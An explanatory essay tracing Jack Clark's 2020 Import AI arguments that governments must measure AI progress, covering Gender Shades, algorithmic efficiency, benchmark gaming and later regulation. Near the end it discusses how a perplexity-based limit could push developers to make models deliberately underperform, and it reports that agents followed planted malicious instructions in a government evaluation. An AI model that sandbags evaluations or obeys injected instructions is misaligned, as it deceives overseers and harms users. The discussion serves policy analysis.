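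In April, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two researchers in Taiwan released YOLOv4, which was about 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's last version. When asked for his opinion, Redmon said it didn't matter what he thought. Clark concluded in issue 196 that the new version showed the "inherent inevitability of certain kinds of technical progress". By issue 201, in June, another developer had released a YOLOv5, and people were complaining about its benchmarks and disputing its right to the name. Clark compared Redmon to the hero of the novel *Fight Club*, who renounces the clubs he founded but finds other people still running them. By 2025 the series had passed version 12.

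The developers of DeepFaceLab, an open-source program for swapping faces in video, justified publishing it by arguing that such tools were inevitable. As Clark reported in May, they borrowed a sentence from an earlier paper saying that suppressing such methods would not stop their development, would limit them to a small number of experts and might leave policymakers unprepared. Clark was not persuaded that full openness was wise in the long run, since people mostly used deepfakes for pornography. The developers also seem not to notice that their argument supports suppression, since keeping the tool in the hands of a few experts would spare many people from being targeted by everyone else.

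YOLO is a weak test of what a researcher's refusal can achieve, because Redmon stopped working on it after the code was public and Bochkovskiy already maintained a popular copy. Redmon could withhold only his own future work, though even that may have slowed development slightly. The second version came 18 months after the first and the third 16 months after the second, but the fourth took two years. With so few versions, the longer gap may be chance, and rival detectors kept improving in the meantime.

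Refusal has had more effect where fewer people could do the work. In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built a tool for identifying people by face and decided not to release it. The American start-up Clearview AI was selling a similar service to police before the end of the decade. Google's decision did not stop others from building the technology, but for several years the company best placed to offer the public such a search engine did not do so. Given Clearview's example, Clark was right to ask which companies would step in after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their facial recognition sales in June 2020.

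The strongest counterexample was the contact-tracing system Apple and Google designed during the pandemic. Phones using it exchange random codes over Bluetooth and store the codes they receive. Someone who tests positive can upload their own codes, and every other phone checks for a match by itself, so no central database records who met whom. The companies did not allow apps using the system to collect location data. Britain had wanted a central database and built its own app, which worked badly on iPhones because Apple restricted Bluetooth in the background. On 18 June 2020 the government abandoned that app and switched to the companies' design.

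Two companies could overrule a government on privacy because they controlled the software on nearly every smartphone. Neither Redmon nor anyone else had such control over YOLO once its code was public. OpenAI's API gave it some control over GPT-3, but only until other developers released comparable models for anyone to download.

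## The case for measuring AI progress

OpenAI could monitor how its customers used GPT-3, but governments had no comparable way to monitor the AI industry. In the autumn of 2020, Clark argued in *Import AI 220* that governments would have to be able to measure AI before they could regulate it.

### The argument

The fullest version of this case came a year later, after Clark had moved to Anthropic, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). The paper argued that companies were putting AI on the market faster than governments could find out what it did. Officials usually learned about a new technique by calling experts together, which was slow and worked only if someone already knew there was something to discuss. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track AI continuously and use the results in their decisions, much as they do with inflation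 and road traffic.

AI is easier to measure than many industries. Researchers publish quickly and openly, and they score their systems on shared tests, so much of the data already exists. The systems that surprised governments had also spent years in research before they were deployed. An agency that followed the papers on face recognition would have seen accuracy rising and concerns about bias growing, and could have paid for audits or better datasets before the technology spread. The scaling laws also allowed rough forecasts of systems that nobody had built yet.

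Early knowledge would also let governments intervene more lightly. They could rank commercial systems by fairness or efficiency, much as the Energy Star label does for appliances, and leave buyers to put pressure on the makers of the worst ones. Where a law set a standard, governments could keep testing products after they went on sale, because developers regularly update AI systems with new data and a system that passed at first may later fail.

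### Contests and a trial in the newsletter

In the first half of 2020 Clark mostly made this case by discussing individual benchmarks. Issue 182, in January, opened with the end of DAWNBench, a Stanford contest that compared how quickly and cheaply combinations of software, chips and cloud services could train or run a model. Its organizers were closing it in favour of MLPerf, a similar project backed by companies and universities. Clark praised their discipline, because overlapping contests split the entries and make results harder to compare. MLPerf has since become the standard test for AI chips, and chipmakers such as NVIDIA both help to run it and submit results.

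In issue 196 Clark discussed the AI City Challenge, in which more than 300 teams had entered software for analysing traffic video. The Chinese company Baidu, twice with a university partner, won three of the four tracks: counting vehicles by the turns they made, recognizing the same vehicle in different images, and spotting anomalies such as crashes. Carnegie Mellon University won the fourth, tracking vehicles across a city's cameras. Clark argued from these results that people would come to judge states by their "information capacity", meaning how well states analyse themselves and make rapid changes, just as people had judged them by their resources in the twentieth century. He thought most people in the West were failing to notice how closely Asian governments and technology companies worked together.

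A workshop contest is weak evidence for a claim about national power. Its results depend on who chose to enter and how hard they tried, and a good score at counting cars does not mean that a city government can act on the count. The results are more useful as a cheap early sign that officials should look more closely, which is how Whittlestone and Clark later proposed using such data.

Also in issue 196, Clark tried out a summarizing tool, which was a more direct kind of measurement. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had collected almost 4,000 very short summaries of AI papers for training and testing such tools. Researchers usually score a summarizer by counting the words and phrases its summaries share with human-written ones. Clark instead pasted the abstract, introduction and conclusion of three papers into the online demo and read the output. For a paper on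 AI bias in diagnosing retinal disease, the tool returned little more than a reworded title, which could share many words with a good summary while adding nothing for the reader. The second result was also a reworded title, and the third gave some idea of the paper's method but broke off mid-sentence. Clark expected decent summarizers within a couple of years, which was about right, since general-purpose chatbots could do the job by 2023.

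### Gender Shades

The best example of measurement changing what companies did is Gender Shades, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They suspected that good average scores were hiding failures, because the usual test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces. So they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. They then ran the photographs through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

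| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Across all the faces, the products were wrong only 6% to 12% of the time. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4% and IBM's to 17%. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity pushed the first three companies to improve without a law requiring it.

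The larger changes came in June 2020. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. In issue 201 Clark attributed these decisions to several years of research, beginning with Gender Shades, combined with the politics of the moment. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd had begun about two weeks earlier. Gender Shades had been public for more than two years, so it probably explains the form of the companies' response better than its timing. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

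Amazon had objected to the second audit, arguing that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a database, which is what police do. That was a fair point, but NIST had since tested matching software from 99 developers. As van der Merwe reported in issue 182, most of the programs produced more false matches for some groups than for others, generally by a factor of 10 to 100.

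Accuracy was only part of the dispute. IBM also objected to mass surveillance, which works better with a system that recognizes everyone equally well. Measurement can establish the software's error rate, but governments still have to decide whether the police should have even accurate software.

### Counting compute at a fixed score

Researchers usually report progress as a higher score and leave out how much compute they used, which makes it hard to tell whether better ideas or more compute produced the gain. In May 2020, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown published *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which measured how much less compute it took to reach a fixed score as methods improved.

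They chose the level of AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough on ImageNet. In their tests, the correct label was among AlexNet's top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained a series of later networks until each matched that figure, then calculated:

training compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

EfficientNet, a Google design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same level, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the full set of training images and half as many operations in each pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capability every two years, gives a gain of only 11 times over the same period. The two gains multiply, so they would make reaching AlexNet's level nearly 500 times cheaper.

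The 44-fold gain depends partly on when AlexNet's training is assumed to stop. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. The halving time would have lengthened only to about 17 months, so it is less sensitive to this choice than the total gain is. The trend may not hold for other tasks, because Hernandez and Brown had data for only a few, all of them ones on which the field had made good progress. In translation, they found a 61-fold reduction in training compute over three years. Their method measures progress only after a system first reaches the target score, which leaves out the ideas that made reaching it possible, so they thought they had probably underestimated progress.

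Measured progress also depends on the unit. DAWNBench entrants cut the cost of training a network to a higher ImageNet score from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold saving. For the same score, Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold reduction in the operations needed over about four years. Dollar costs also fall when cloud services get cheaper, chips improve or programmers use them more fully.

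The main lesson for policymakers was that compute figures from different years need adjusting, because a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. OpenAI compared this to adjusting money for inflation, although inflation makes money worth less over time. Van der Merwe made a similar adjustment in issue 199 of Clark's newsletter. Each year, better algorithms let a given amount of compute achieve 70% more, and a dollar bought 20% more compute, so a dollar spent on training achieved about twice as much as the year before (1.7 × 1.2 ≈ 2).

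Progress on language models seems to have been faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates in which the requirement halves every six to eight months. Their agreement provides only limited support for that rate, because one is based on training compute, another is inferred from falling prices, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

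### Beaten tests and gamed scores

AI was also matching human performance on new benchmarks sooner. By Hernandez and Brown's count, it took 15 years to match people at reading handwritten digits on the MNIST test and seven years on ImageNet, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. A test that AI has passed often turns out to have measured a narrower ability than it seemed to, and a harder replacement can have the same problem. In issue 220 Clark summarized a blogger, writing as "Z", who argued that the first system to pass a test of general intelligence is likely to be one specialized for that test.

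Clark agreed that any single set of measures would be flawed, and proposed ever-larger collections of tests. For the same reason, he had welcomed the jiant toolkit earlier that October in Import AI (2020). The toolkit lets researchers run more than 50 language tests.

Clark had heard the objections at length by then. He co-chaired Stanford's AI Index, which brought together more than 150 people in October 2019 to discuss how to measure AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarized the talks, several of which were warnings. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, pointed out that claims of "human-level" performance always refer to scores on narrow tests. A person asked to complete "Father Chrostmas is also known as" will ignore the misspelling and answer "Santa Claus", but a high-scoring program might not.

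Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco discussed Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Her example was Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company that consulted Indigenous people about a development. Its 1,500-page report mentioned the consultation many times but included none of the 14 resulting recommendations. The company would still have met a target that only required it to consult people. Thomas recommended combining numbers with qualitative evidence and giving the people affected a real say.

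A bigger collection of tests makes it harder to succeed by specializing in one, but it does not help if the questions have leaked into the training data, as some had with GPT-3. In *Import AI 387* (2024), Clark covered an Apple study that slightly changed the questions in a popular mathematics test. The results suggested that most language models had partly learned the test itself, though larger models were less affected by the changes.

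Test designers can also make shortcuts harder to use. In issue 198, Clark described Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge, which included memes that are offensive only when the words and picture are combined. For example, "Love the way you smell today" becomes an insult over a photograph of a skunk. AI systems got about 65% of the memes right, compared with about 85% for people.

### Who does the measuring

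Clark had a stake in this. OpenAI sponsored the AI Index, along with Google and McKinsey, and its models were among those that governments would be measuring. A company can benefit from tests that make its products look good, and from officials continuing to measure AI when they might otherwise legislate.

Clark had already put his name to proposals that would make life harder for AI companies. With dozens of others, he co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which came out in April and covered how outsiders could check what developers say about their own systems. Its ten proposals included independent audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, a shared record of incidents, and more computing power for academics so that they could test companies' claims. The report notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it, so it is only a rough guide to Clark's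 own views.

Whittlestone and Clark dealt with the conflict of interest more directly. They wanted governments to set the goals and keep control of the main datasets and tools, even if universities or companies did some of the work. They predicted that companies would otherwise fund their own measurement bodies, designed around commercial interests. They also wanted governments to track who was using large amounts of compute, to get early warning of powerful new systems.

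But their proposal had a gap that suited AI companies. In a footnote, they said governments should test what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal work. Under that rule, officials could not have tested a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

### What governments have done since

Britain has gone further than the footnote suggested. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said that it had tested more than 30 models and that the share of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks models could complete had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark meant by monitoring, since a public body repeats similar tests and reports the trend,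 but the testing depends on companies' cooperation.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof of American superiority. This shows that governments have a stake in the results too, though it doesn't make the tests wrong.

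The European Union uses compute as a warning sign, much as Whittlestone and Clark suggested. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, and it presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold has the problem that Hernandez and Brown identified. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then two years later a developer can match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the compute. The Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold for this reason.

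American states have relied more on companies' own reports. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governments have therefore accepted much of Clark's argument, but they still depend heavily on information that companies agree to provide.

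### Perplexity as a limit

Late in 2026, AI companies began to argue about using a measurement to slow themselves down. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the suggested yardstick, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

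perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of about 10, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that developers can calculate on new text without writing new test questions. It also tends to fall smoothly as models grow, whereas scores on particular tasks can jump, as GPT-3's did in arithmetic. It is also somewhat related to quality, since Google's raters preferred the versions of Meena with lower perplexity.

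Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws for loss and was now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions.

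OpenAI's earlier work supports the first objection. People preferred answers from its small model trained on human ratings to answers from GPT-3, but a limit based on predicting text would have restricted GPT-3 first.

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look weaker. They could train a model to predict ordinary text less accurately while keeping its ability to write code or plan an attack. Testers would then have to detect deliberate underperformance, which is harder than checking whether a model has seen the questions before.

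Using many tests, as Clark recommended in 2020, would cover more of what a model can do. But developers would then have to agree on what happens when a model exceeds the limit on one test but not on another. Unless governments took part, the companies making that decision would be the ones the limit was supposed to restrain.
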